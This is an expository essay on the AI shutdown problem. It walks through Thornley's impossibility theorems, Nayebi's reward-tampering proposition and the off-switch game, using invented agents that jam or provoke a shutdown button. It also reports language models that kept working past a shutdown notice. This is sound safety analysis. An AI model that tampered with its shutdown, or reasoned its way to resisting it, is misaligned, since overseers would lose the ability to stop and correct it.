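# Impossibility theorems and single observed failures as evidence about whether AI systems will accept shutdown

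## Corrigibility and two kinds of negative result

Corrigibility is an AI agent's disposition to accept correction from the people who oversee it. An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, whether it is a few equations or a large trained model. Correction can mean changing the agent's goals or fixing its code, but researchers have mostly studied shutdown, the bluntest form. An agent usually achieves less of its goal if it is shut down, so a capable agent with almost any goal has some reason to avoid shutdown.

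Two kinds of negative result bear on whether AI systems will act on that reason. A no-go theorem proves that no agent meeting certain conditions can be both useful and neutral about its own shutdown, though perhaps no one will build an agent that meets those conditions. An exhibited failure is a case in which a particular agent, on paper or in a laboratory, resists or evades shutdown, and other agents may not do the same.

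### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term to the research literature. By its definition, a corrigible agent at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

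That is a lot to formalise at once, so they worked on a miniature. The agent takes one action, the programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it, and the agent sees which and takes a final action. The agent maximises expected utility: it attaches a number to every possible course of events and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. The programmers already have a utility function U<sub>N</sub>, a flawed first attempt at stating their own goals. They need a utility function U that meets five desiderata:

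1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring a press about.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U<sub>N</sub>.

Soares and colleagues used the shutdown button to study the incentives in a small formal setting, and did not intend it for real machines.

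Desiderata 2 and 3 pull in opposite directions. Let c be the utility the agent gets from shutting down after a press. Suppose it can lower the probability of a press by δ, at a cost of χ in ordinary utility, and that an uninterrupted run is worth v after it has paid that cost. If q is the probability of no press when the agent does not interfere, the algebra in *Corrigibility* implies that interference pays whenever

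δ(v − c) > qχ.

In a made-up example, an uninterrupted run is worth 80 to the agent, or 75 if it has tampered, and being shut down is worth c. The chance of a press is 50% if the agent does nothing, 10% if it blocks the button and 90% if it provokes the programmers. The agent then blocks the button when c is below 68.75, provokes a press when c is above 81.25, and leaves the button alone in between. This range narrows as the loss from tampering shrinks, and with no loss only c = 80 removes the incentive to tamper. A designer who knows these values can set c within the range, but the value of continuing may change widely during a run. If it rises far enough after c is set, the agent gains a reason to avoid shutdown.

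Later work often uses a shorter statement of the problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines it as designing agents that (1) shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) don't try to prevent or cause the press, and (3) otherwise pursue goals competently. The same three parts appear in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). An agent that meets the second requirement is shutdown-neutral, and one that meets the third is useful. This definition is narrower than corrigibility because it doesn't require agents to repair the button, accept new goals or build obedient successors.

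Thornley gives the agent three options. It can Leave the button alone, in which case it expects a press with probability g. It can try to Prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to Cause one, which raises it to h, so that 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1. These probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. An agent that reliably picks Prevent is shutdown-averse, and one that reliably picks Cause is shutdown-seeking.

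Researchers disagree about whether Cause is a fault. Soares and colleagues feared that an agent that wanted to be shut down but could not reach the button might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press it. Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), think this danger is less serious and defend such agents as a promising approach to safety, because one that worked out how to escape human control would shut itself off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. In Thorstad's version, only Prevent breaks the second requirement.

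### Preferences, indifference and gaps

The theorems concern an agent's preferences and use a few terms from decision theory. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, informally one possible "life" of the agent. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories that reflects the agent's beliefs. For instance, choosing Prevent gives the agent a lottery in which long lives are more likely than under Leave.

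Thornley starts from weak preference, written X ≿ Y, which means roughly that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. Three relations follow:

- The agent prefers X to Y if X ≿ Y but not Y ≿ X.
- It is indifferent between them if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X.
- It has a preferential gap between them if neither holds.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) uses "preference" as shorthand for behaviour, so none of this requires an agent to have an inner life. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each.

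A single choice doesn't show whether someone is indifferent between two options or has a preferential gap between them, but their response to a small improvement in one option does. Thornley illustrates this in *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* with two envelopes that each contain three dollar bills. If one envelope gains a fourth bill, you will take that one every time, which shows that you were indifferent before. But if you can't decide between careers as an accountant and a clown at particular salaries, an extra dollar a year for the clown probably won't settle it, which shows that you have a preferential gap.

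Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, which rules out gaps. Any agent that ranks all lotteries by a single utility number satisfies it. If accountant has the same number as both clown and better-paid clown, then the extra dollar has added no utility. The agents in the 2015 model all rank lotteries by a single utility number.

### Four letter-sorters

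In an invented example, an office machine sorts letters until evening unless a supervisor presses a button at noon to stop it. If the machine only sorts, it finishes 40 letters by noon and, if not stopped, 80 by evening. It can also spend part of the morning jamming the button or provoking the supervisor, either of which reduces its total by 5 letters. The chance of a press is 50% if it does neither (Leave), 10% if it jams the button (Prevent) and 90% if it provokes the supervisor (Cause). The expected number of letters sorted is therefore 60 for Leave, 71 for Prevent and 39 for Cause.

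To count as useful, a machine must at least prefer more letters to fewer when it compares two shifts of the same length. Thornley sets a similar minimum, because nobody could rely on an agent without such preferences to do its job. The following four designs all stop if the supervisor presses the button.

| Machine | How it chooses | Option | Useful? | Shutdown-neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | One point per letter; maximises expected points | Prevent | Yes | No |
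| Idler | No points for anything; stands still when options tie | Leave | No | Yes |
| Quitter | Loses a point for every hour it runs | Cause | No | No |
| Splitter | Compares letters only between shifts of equal length | Leave | Yes | Yes |

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a counterpart to Quitter from a 2016 model by Martin and colleagues. In that model, every state brings a negative reward except an inescapable "death" state, where the reward is zero. An optimal agent that knows this goes to the death state immediately, so it is fairly safe but not very useful.

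Splitter is a simplified version of the agents Thornley proposes to train. It rejects any option if another yields more letters on both a short shift and a long one. Leaving the button alone yields 40 letters on a short shift and 80 on a long one, while tampering yields 35 and 75, so Splitter leaves the button alone. It has no preference between a short shift with 40 letters and a long one with 75, and still has none if the long shift yields 80 instead, so it has a preferential gap between them.

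If jamming the button used no resources, all three options would yield the same letters at each length, and Splitter's preferences would not settle the choice. The neutrality that Thornley claims for such agents therefore means only that they won't give up anything they value to shift probability between long and short lives. They might still touch the button when doing so loses them nothing.

### What each result asserts and what refutes it

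The phrase "no-go theorem" comes from physics. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines it as a formal argument that several physically plausible assumptions cannot all be true if some of a theory's predictions hold, so that physicists must give up at least one assumption. The shutdown version has this form, where A stands for the theorem's conditions, U for useful and N for shutdown-neutral:

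∀x [(A(x) ∧ U(x)) → ¬N(x)]

The formula means that no useful agent that satisfies A is shutdown-neutral. A is usually a set of several conditions, so an agent that is both useful and shutdown-neutral must violate at least one of them. Thornley uses three theorems of this general kind as a guide to where a solution might lie. Two of them include Completeness among their conditions.

We can also prove a small no-go theorem for the office. A machine satisfies A if it scores k points per letter, for some fixed k of zero or more, counts nothing else and maximises its expected points. A useful machine that satisfies A has k above zero, so its three options are worth 60k, 71k and 39k points, and it picks Prevent whatever the exact value of k. The proof covers infinitely many machines that nobody has built. The theorem is restricted to useful machines because Idler satisfies A with k = 0 and is perfectly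 neutral.

However, an agent can be non-neutral about shutdown without resisting it. Quitter, for example, prefers to stop. A theorem that concludes ¬N therefore doesn't establish whether its agents prevent shutdown or seek it. That takes a further argument, which the arithmetic provides in the office example.

A no-go theorem is also a claim that something does not exist, in this case an agent that satisfies A and is both useful and neutral. It would be trivially true if no agent satisfied A. Stove, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, pointed out that two contingent statements cannot contradict each other if they merely deny that something exists. "There are no black ravens" and "there are no non-black ravens" are both true in a world without ravens. Similarly, a no-go theorem about agents of kind A and a guarantee that every agent of kind G is useful and neutral can both be true.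 Together they imply only that no agent is of both kinds, so they conflict only if someone produces an agent that is both A and G.

An exhibited failure asserts existence. With B for a description of the agent and its situation, and R for "resists or evades shutdown", its form is

∃x [B(x) ∧ R(x)]

One agent is enough to establish the claim, as Counter does in the office. Trained systems provide another example. Thorstad recounts that some of the language models Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested went on solving maths problems after a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Well-behaved agents, however many there are, do not refute such a claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates the general point with unicorns, since failing to see one in a particular place does not establish that there are none elsewhere.

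An exhibited failure can refute a guarantee, a claim of the form ∀x [G(x) → ¬R(x)], provided that the agent that failed has property G. Suppose the makers of the letter-sorters promise that no machine with a working button and a harmless job will ever interfere with its own shutdown. Counter has both and jams the button, so the promise is false. Counter would not refute a promise that covered only machines that compare shifts of equal length, because it is not one of them.

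The third form is the exhibited success, one agent that is both useful and neutral:

∃x [C(x) ∧ U(x) ∧ N(x)]

Here C describes the agent. Splitter is such a case, and it refutes the unrestricted claim that no useful agent is shutdown-neutral, ∀x [U(x) → ¬N(x)]. The office theorem, which is restricted to A, stays true. The theorem and the facts about Splitter together imply only that Splitter lies outside A, and it does, because it has no points per letter with which to weigh a short shift against a long one. Refuting the restricted claim would take a success that also satisfies A, and a valid proof rules that out.

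*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) constructs a less simplified example of success. The method starts from nearly any goal and first gives the agent a way to refuse updates, including shutdown, without losing reward, so that it never gains by blocking them in ways that reduce its reward. It then replaces the goal with a new one, which scores each action by how well it would serve the old goal if the agent refused updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent therefore does the same work as before and accepts the update. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible, in the sense that a promise to keep the goal in place through official updates would never change which actions are best. The paper also proves that the agent loses no expected reward up to the first update request, assuming that an action has the same effects whatever goal motivates it. The case where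 the agent can block an update without losing reward remains unresolved, much as it does for Splitter.

Hudson also trained agents in a gridworld, a small grid of tiles that an agent moves across. To reach its target, the agent had to cross a tile that sometimes sent a shutdown signal unless the agent had first pressed a button to disable it. The intended behaviour was to disable the tile only when it was not an official channel. Agents with the transformed goal did this at a high rate. Agents that had standard training, earned extra reward for updates, or had acceptance hard-coded almost never did.

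A success bears on a theorem only if "useful" and "neutral" mean the same thing in both, and often they don't. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained gridworld agents that, as Thorstad reports, came close to the best possible scores for both Usefulness and Neutrality. They measure Usefulness as the number of coins an agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in a life of that length. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each available length of life. In one of Thorstad's examples, a button extends the game from two steps to five. An agent that presses it half the time gets a perfect Neutrality score, even though it delays its own shutdown each time it presses the button.

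## The case for theorems about whole classes of agents

A proof covers every agent that meets its conditions, including agents that nobody has built yet, whereas a test like the one in the gridworlds covers only the agents tested and the situations the testers thought of. This matters for shutdown because people worry most about agents more capable than any they can test today, and a failed test on such an agent might come too late. Thornley illustrates this with MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. As far as anyone can tell, MuZero doesn't know that people can shut it down, and it couldn't stop them anyway, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. Its perfect record of shutting down is therefore no evidence about an agent that understands its off-switch and can disable it.

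A theorem also has explicit conditions. If a language model dodges a shutdown script, the cause could be its training, the wording of the prompt or something else, whereas an agent can escape a theorem's conclusion only by violating at least one of the conditions. Thornley suggests asking, for each condition, whether we could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help keep the agent from tampering with its shutdown button. On a first pass, Thornley found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

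Soares and colleagues showed in 2015 that agents that maximise expected utility often have incentives to tamper with the shutdown button. Thornley's three theorems cover a wider class of agents and specify when an incentive to tamper leads to tampering. They also link the danger to an agent's ability to tell better work from worse and its willingness to give something up now to get more later, both of which make it useful. If that is right, ordinary product improvements will make the danger worse. Finding a safe design wouldn't be enough if it were useless, because developers might still choose to build useful agents that are unsafe.

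### The First Theorem: from preferences to actions

The First Theorem concerns the choice between Leave, Prevent and Cause in what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state. In such a state, the agent's choice changes only the probability that the button is pressed, not what would happen after a press or without one. The office machine would be in this state if jamming the button and provoking the supervisor took no time away from the letters.

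Thornley posted the paper on the online forum LessWrong under an earlier title, *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*. One reader objected that any competent agent lowers the chance that the shutdown button will be pressed, if only by working so well that nobody wants to stop it. Thornley replied that the theorem excludes such effects because it covers only states in which the agent can influence the probability of shutdown and nothing else. In those states, he said, we want the agent to have no preference among its options.

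Call the lottery that the agent expects after a press P, and the lottery it expects if the button stays up U. The theorem has six conditions:

1. **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer. Suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down now and staying on for a utility of 1. Then someone adds a third option, staying on for a utility of 2, and the agent becomes indifferent between that and shutting down, so that it now prefers shutting down to staying on for 1. This agent violates the condition.
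2. **Backward Induction.** The agent predicts what it would choose, or get without choosing, at the next step after each action it could take now. It uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives it. It needs to look only one step ahead.
3. **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** The agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Leave, Prevent or Cause. It may care a great deal about whether someone presses the button, but it doesn't mind having tampered as such.
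4. **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it doesn't care how a lottery divides probability between them. A lottery with a 10% chance of X, 40% of Y and 50% of Z is as good to it as one with 30% of X, 20% of Y and 50% of Z.
5. **Transitivity.** If the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
6. **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

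Thornley also assumes that an agent never takes an action if it prefers another available one. By the theorem, an agent that meets the six conditions will then reliably choose Prevent in every shutdown-influencing state if it prefers U to P, and Cause if it prefers P to U.

Trajectories include the agent's own actions, so U and P each have three versions, for Leave, Prevent and Cause. The versions of U differ only in whether the agent tampered, so the agent is indifferent between them by conditions 3 and 4. The same is true of P. By transitivity, if the agent prefers one version of U to the matching version of P, it does so for all three.

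In the last step, Backward Induction implies that the agent treats Leave as a chance g of P and 1 − g of U, and Prevent as a smaller chance f of P and a larger chance 1 − f of U. If it prefers U to P, Better Chances implies that it prefers Prevent to Leave. In the office example, the chance of the long shift is 90% under Prevent, 50% under Leave and 10% under Cause. A machine that prefers the long shift by even one letter will jam the button every time, since jamming has no drawback. If the agent instead prefers P to U, the same argument shows that it prefers Cause to Leave.

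Most of these conditions are hard to fault. Thornley notes that an agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead, and that Better Chances seems to be a minimum requirement for acting sensibly under uncertainty. Thorstad doubts that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe, but he challenges only the third condition. He does note that some decision theorists reject Transitivity, Backward Induction or Option Set Independence.

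Thornley chose the fourth condition as a slightly weaker version of Independence, the axiom of expected utility theory that a preference between two lotteries stays the same when you mix each of them with the same third lottery. In the discussion of *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, Thornley later conceded that the difference is small, because basically every decision theory with defenders that violates Independence also violates the fourth condition. The theorem therefore covers few agents that violate Independence. It extends beyond expected utility maximizers mainly because it doesn't assume Completeness.

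The First Theorem doesn't rule out neutral agents, however, because it applies only if the agent prefers one of U and P to the other. If the agent has no preference between them, the same six conditions imply that it has none between Leave, Prevent and Cause either, because by Better Chances a preference for Prevent would require a preference for U. *Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem* credits the First Theorem with showing that a large class of agents cannot be a solution. The First Theorem alone doesn't show this, since an agent that never cared about the button would satisfy all six conditions and leave it alone. The stronger conclusion also requires a reason to think that useful agents care whether the button is pressed.

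### The Second Theorem: how discrimination creates preferences about shutdown

The Second Theorem supplies most of that reason. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. If an agent with these three properties lacks a preference between X and Y, then any option it prefers to one it also prefers to the other, and any option it ranks below one it also ranks below the other.

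To prove this, suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y. By Completeness, it must be indifferent, so X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X. Let X⁺ be something the agent prefers to X. Then X⁺ ≿ X and X ≿ Y, so X⁺ ≿ Y by Transitivity. If Y ≿ X⁺ were also true, then X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X⁺ would give X ≿ X⁺, which contradicts the preference for X⁺. So the agent prefers X⁺ to Y. The other cases work the same way. Suppose someone is torn between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown, and an extra dollar doesn't change that. This person is a counterexample to the conclusion and violates Completeness.

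Thornley applies the theorem to an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its run can be short or long, depending on when someone presses the button, and in either case it can find 0 to 5 facts. Thornley assumes that the agent prefers more facts to fewer between runs of the same length. This assumption doesn't cover its preferences between short and long runs.

There are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. Suppose the agent lacked a preference between the short run with 3 facts and each of two long runs, one with 3 facts and one with 4. It prefers the long run with 4 facts to the one with 3, so by the Second Theorem it must also prefer the long run with 4 facts to the short run, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to every short run, so each belongs to at most one pair in which the agent lacks a preference. There are therefore at most 6 such pairs, and the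 agent has a preference in at least 30.

The simplest agent of this kind counts facts and ignores the length of the run. Its 36 comparisons look like this, where L means that it prefers the long run, S that it prefers the short run, and = that it is indifferent:

| Facts in short run | Long run: 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | = | L | L | L | L | L |
| 1 | S | = | L | L | L | L |
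| 2 | S | S | = | L | L | L |
| 3 | S | S | S | = | L | L |
| 4 | S | S | S | S | = | L |
| 5 | S | S | S | S | S | = |

More generally, if the agent distinguishes n levels of success at each length, it can lack a preference in at most n of the n² pairs. With 100 levels, that is 1% of the pairs. An agent that makes fewer distinctions can lack a preference in a larger share. If it treated 0 and 1 facts as the same, and likewise 2 and 3, and 4 and 5, it could lack a preference in up to 12 of the 36 pairs. If it noticed no differences, it could lack a preference in all 36, but it would be useless. Thornley calls the example with 36 pairs "unduly precise", because a useful agent only needs to prefer more facts by and large. A few ties or lapses would change the count, but as long as the agent has many preferences between runs of the same length, it will have many between runs of different lengths.

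Together, the two theorems show that an agent tampers with the button whenever tampering has no downside and the button decides between a short run and a long run that the agent doesn't rank equally. They don't show whether the agent will try to cause a press or prevent one. An agent that prefers every short run to every long one, for example, has a preference in all 36 pairs and always tries to cause a press.

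The figure of 30 in 36 is also a count of possible pairs rather than a frequency, and some of those pairs may hardly ever come up. An agent that finds facts at a steady rate will mostly face choices from the upper right of the table, where the long run contains more facts, and there the fact-counter always prevents a press. If the extra time were worthless to it, the choices would lie on the diagonal and it would have no reason to interfere. How often an agent tampers therefore depends on which choices it faces in its work, and the theorem doesn't specify those.

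### The Third Theorem: how patience pays for tampering

In practice, an agent that tampers with the button loses time it could spend on its job. Thornley uses the Third Theorem to argue against relying on this loss to keep useful agents from tampering.

The theorem needs a measure of how well the agent does at each step. Thornley uses a number, so a trajectory can be written as a list. For the fact-finder, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means that it finds 6 facts at step 1 and 2 at step 2, then shuts down at step 3 after a press. To ensure that these lists include everything that matters to the agent's preferences, Thornley assumes Pareto Indifference, which says that the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same numbers at every step and the press comes at the same step. The other conditions are Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness.

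Patience is a willingness to give up something early for a later gain. Take a trajectory M in which the agent gets i at some early step and j at a later one. M⁺ is the same except that the agent gives up e at the early step and gains ke at the later one. M⁻ is the reverse trade, in which the agent gains e early and loses le later. The agent is patient about this case if it prefers M⁺ to M and M to M⁻. It is minimally patient if there is at least one such case, for some amounts e, k and l. This is a weak condition because each action starts a new step, so an agent that failed it would care only about the result of its next action. Thornley expects that such an agent would look to us as if it were "flailing wildly".

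Now let S be the trajectory that matches M until just before the later step, at which point someone presses the button and the agent shuts down. By Completeness, there are three possibilities:

- The agent prefers M to S. It also prefers M⁺ to M, so by Transitivity it prefers M⁺ to S. It would give up e early on to avoid shutdown.
- The agent prefers S to M. It also prefers M to M⁻, so it prefers S to M⁻. It would forgo the extra e early on to have the shutdown.
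- The agent is indifferent between M and S. Then it prefers M⁺ to S and S to M⁻, so both of these results hold.

In every case, the agent accepts an early loss to cause or avoid a later shutdown. The Third Theorem covers every set of values about which the agent is patient. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice early for a given later gain.

Thornley's example again uses the fact-finder. Suppose the agent is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at step 2 to 50 facts at step 1, whatever happens afterwards. This is a modest demand, since waiting one step more than doubles the yield. Suppose also that it sees no value in an extra step in which it finds nothing and then shuts down. Then:

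⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ ~ ⟨50, shutdown⟩

The preference on the left comes from patience, and the indifference on the right comes from the assumption about empty steps. By Transitivity, the agent prefers the first trajectory to the last. It would rather find nothing at step 1 and 101 facts at step 2 than find 50 facts at step 1 and shut down at step 2. It is therefore willing to give up 50 facts, and any resources it would have used to find them, to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding 101.

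How much the agent will forgo depends on its patience. If it values a fact one step later at γ times a fact now, where γ is its discount factor, it will forgo up to 101γ facts. The example requires only that γ exceed 50/101, or about 0.495. At γ = 0.9 the agent would forgo 90 facts, and at γ = 0.99 it would forgo 99. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) contains a similar result, that a misaligned agent has an incentive to confront the people who control it if and only if its discount factor is above a threshold.

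The example with 101 facts doesn't use Completeness. The assumption about empty steps replaces it by making the agent indifferent between a trajectory that ends in an empty step and the shorter one without that step. Transitivity then extends this comparison to other pairs of short and long trajectories. The theorem leaves open whether an agent prevents or causes shutdown, but the assumption about empty steps implies that this agent prevents it.

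The example also compares outcomes that are certain, whereas real tampering may fail. Suppose that the agent simply maximises the expected number of facts, and that tampering uses up step 1 and lowers the probability of a press from g to f. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 50 + 101(1 − g) facts, and if it tampers, it expects 101(1 − f). Tampering is better only if

101(g − f) > 50,

which means that it must lower the probability of a press by at least 50 percentage points, in round numbers. With the office's figures of 50% and 10%, the agent gains 40.4 facts in expectation and loses 50, so it leaves the button alone. An agent that would pay 50 facts for a guarantee can thus refuse to pay them for a fairly effective attempt. Thornley accepts that costs can deter tampering, and asks whether people can ensure that the actual costs always exceed what a patient agent is willing to pay.

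### How far the proofs reach

Usefulness does not appear in any of the three theorems. To conclude that no agent in the class is both useful and shutdown-neutral, Thornley adds the premise that a useful agent must have many preferences between trajectories of the same length and must be patient in many cases. This premise is very plausible, and Thornley supports it with examples like the fact-finder but does not prove it. Someone who thinks an agent could do valuable work with few such preferences, or with very little patience, can accept all three theorems and reject the conclusion.

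A single preference between two long trajectories is enough to show that an agent can fail to be neutral about shutdown. If the agent satisfies Completeness and the six conditions of the First Theorem, then by the Second Theorem it must have a preference between any given short trajectory and at least one of the two long ones. It will therefore tamper in a shutdown-influencing state where the button decides between such a pair, provided that such a state is possible. The stronger premise about many preferences is needed to show that agents will tamper often.

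With M(x, s) for "agent x tampers with the button in situation s", this argument gives a statement of the form

∀x ∃s M(x, s).

The theorems show that every useful agent in the class tampers in some situation, but that situation can differ from agent to agent. Suppose a short run, in which the button is pressed, would yield 3 facts, and a long run, in which it isn't, would yield 5. An agent that only counts facts prevents a press. An agent that subtracts 2 from its count for a long run is indifferent, so it has no reason to touch the button. But if the long run yielded only 4 facts, the second agent would prefer the short run and would try to cause a press. The theorems don't show that there is one situation in which every agent tampers, let alone that every agent tampers in every situation.

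If a designer tunes an agent until it is neutral in one test, the theorems imply that a useful agent of this class will fail somewhere else. In the 2015 model, for example, a fixed value for shutdown removed the incentive to tamper only while the value of continuing stayed about the same. But a user learns little from the theorems about whether a particular agent will tamper in a particular job, because the agent may never meet a situation in which it would, or may meet one only when it can't reach the button.

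Thornley's wording is cautious. In an abstract from when the paper was forthcoming, Thornley wrote that the theorems "show" that agents that meet the conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button. The published abstract uses "suggest" instead and keeps "often". The weaker verb is right, because how often agents would do this depends on which situations arise and what they would lose by tampering. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on the governance of AI agents, describes the theorems with similar care, as a trade-off in which discrimination and patience "can strengthen" the incentive to manipulate the button.

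Another objection is that the mathematics is too easy. A reader of *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems* called the Second Theorem a well-known fact about complete and transitive preferences, namely that you can treat options as the same if the agent is indifferent between them. The same reader thought the Third Theorem added little to the informal idea that an agent that ever makes early sacrifices for later gains will also make sacrifices to cause or avoid a shutdown. Thornley replied that the detail helps to guide the search for solutions, and that working on results like the Second and Third Theorems had first led him to think that incomplete preferences might help. This seems a fair defence, because the proofs are short enough for a reader to see which condition each step relies on, and that is more useful than depth to someone looking for a condition to drop.

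### Nayebi's Proposition 1

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a different kind of no-go result. It concerns whether agents that maximise a single stream of reward can meet all five desiderata in Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility.

The setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent acts in an environment whose true state it can't fully see. The agent forms beliefs about the state from its observations, receives a reward at each step, and maximises the sum of its expected rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Nayebi allows any finite environment of this kind and adds three elements:

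1. An action OFF, which takes the agent to a state where it stays for ever with a reward of zero.
2. An action REWIRE, which permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant r̄, more than twice as large as any ordinary reward.
3. A set of catastrophic states, which people regard as bad but in which every action earns the agent a positive reward.

Proposition 1 states that no single reward function can satisfy all five desiderata across the class of environments with these elements. Nayebi adds that the result extends to environments where the whole history matters, because the proof depends only on the rewards that follow OFF or REWIRE. Nayebi kept the proposition unchanged in the version published by a machine ethics workshop in 2026.

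The class is enormous, but much of the proof's conclusion follows directly from the three added elements. Nayebi argues that OFF brings zero reward from then on, so the agent won't choose it if continuing is worth more than zero, which the proof assumes "by hypothesis". But OFF is the agent's own action, and nobody in the argument has asked it to stop. An agent that declines to switch itself off without a request is doing what the third desideratum requires. To model a refusal, we would need a request, and then a designer could make the reward negative for every step after the request, so that the agent would do better to stop. The hypothesis that continuing is worth more than zero rules out such a design. REWIRE could restore the argument, since an agent able to replace its losses with a large constant has something to gain by staying on, but then the proof would depend on reward tampering.

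The argument about tampering compares two sums. Suppose that ordinary rewards never exceed 10 per step, that γ is 0.9 and that r̄ is 21. An agent that doesn't tamper can expect at most 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, while one that tampers gets 21/(1 − 0.9) = 210. The agent therefore tampers, which follows directly from the second hypothesis, since that hypothesis makes tampering the highest-reward action in the model.

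The proof also has a gap. The figure of 210 includes 21 for the step in which the agent tampers, but by hypothesis REWIRE replaces only the later rewards, which total 189. The original reward function still determines the reward for the act itself, and the hypothesis sets an upper limit on ordinary rewards but no lower limit. If the act carried a penalty of 90, tampering would earn 99 in total, and an agent that could earn the full 100 without tampering would refrain. The proof therefore needs the further assumption that the designer can't penalise tampering heavily enough when it happens.

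A positive reward isn't enough to attract the agent to a catastrophic state, because other states might have higher rewards. Nayebi therefore builds a new environment with an extra state that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, and gives that state a reward of r̄/2. This is still more than any ordinary reward, which explains the factor of two in the second hypothesis. The agent heads for the catastrophe to reach this reward, but only if it can't use REWIRE, which gives twice as much forever. The argument about catastrophe therefore describes an agent in a different position from the one in the argument about tampering, which can use REWIRE.

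The proposition says that no single reward function makes an agent meet all five desiderata in every environment of the class. It therefore holds if each reward function fails on at least one desideratum in at least one environment. An agent that rewires its reward fails the fifth, because it has stopped pursuing the goal that its programmers gave it. If the agent can't be deterred from REWIRE, the proposition follows without any premise about shutdown. It is therefore much weaker evidence about shutdown than Thornley's theorems, whose conditions don't involve any reward for tampering or for harm.

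Nayebi (2026), in slides for a talk on the paper, described the result as "Basically a formalization of the paperclip maximizer argument!" The paperclip maximiser is an imagined AI that makes paperclips at humanity's expense. The description is apt, but while such a formalisation makes the informal argument's assumptions explicit, it gives no new reason to believe them.

Nayebi blames the use of a single reward, and replaces it with five scores in a strict order of priority, with deference to people first and the task last. In the one-step version, however, the agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, which is also a single number. According to *The Law of Stop*, Benavoli and colleagues proved that no ordinary utility scale can forbid disobedience to a shutdown command in every case, because the penalty would have to be infinitely greater than the reward for any task. In Nayebi's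 one-step game, a large finite weight is enough to keep the task last, because Nayebi limits in advance how much the task can be worth.

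## The case for single exhibited failures

Thornley's theorems support a conclusion about useful agents only when combined with a premise about what those agents prefer. A single observed failure to accept shutdown is enough to refute a guarantee that covers the agent, without any such premise.

A developer who relies on an off switch assumes, perhaps without saying so, a guarantee that the system will stop whenever someone presses it. A critic can challenge that guarantee by showing a failure in an agent simple enough for readers to check every step and see what went wrong.

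### The off-switch game and its guarantee

The best-known guarantee comes from a game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action worth V to a human. The human knows V, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0. The robot tries to get as much value as possible for the human.

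A rational human lets the robot go ahead exactly when V is at least 0. Waiting therefore yields V when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. Let b be the expected benefit from the cases in which the action is good, and d the expected damage from the cases in which it is bad, each weighted by its probability. Then:

- Acting at once is worth b − d.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth b, because the human blocks all the damage.

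Neither b nor d can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, both b and d are positive, and waiting is better than the next best option by the smaller of the two.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. There is a 60% chance that she wants the hotel, with an average value of 30, so b is 18. There is a 40% chance that she doesn't, with an average loss of 20, so d is 8. Booking without asking is worth 10 and asking is worth 18. If Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is still better, but only by half a point.

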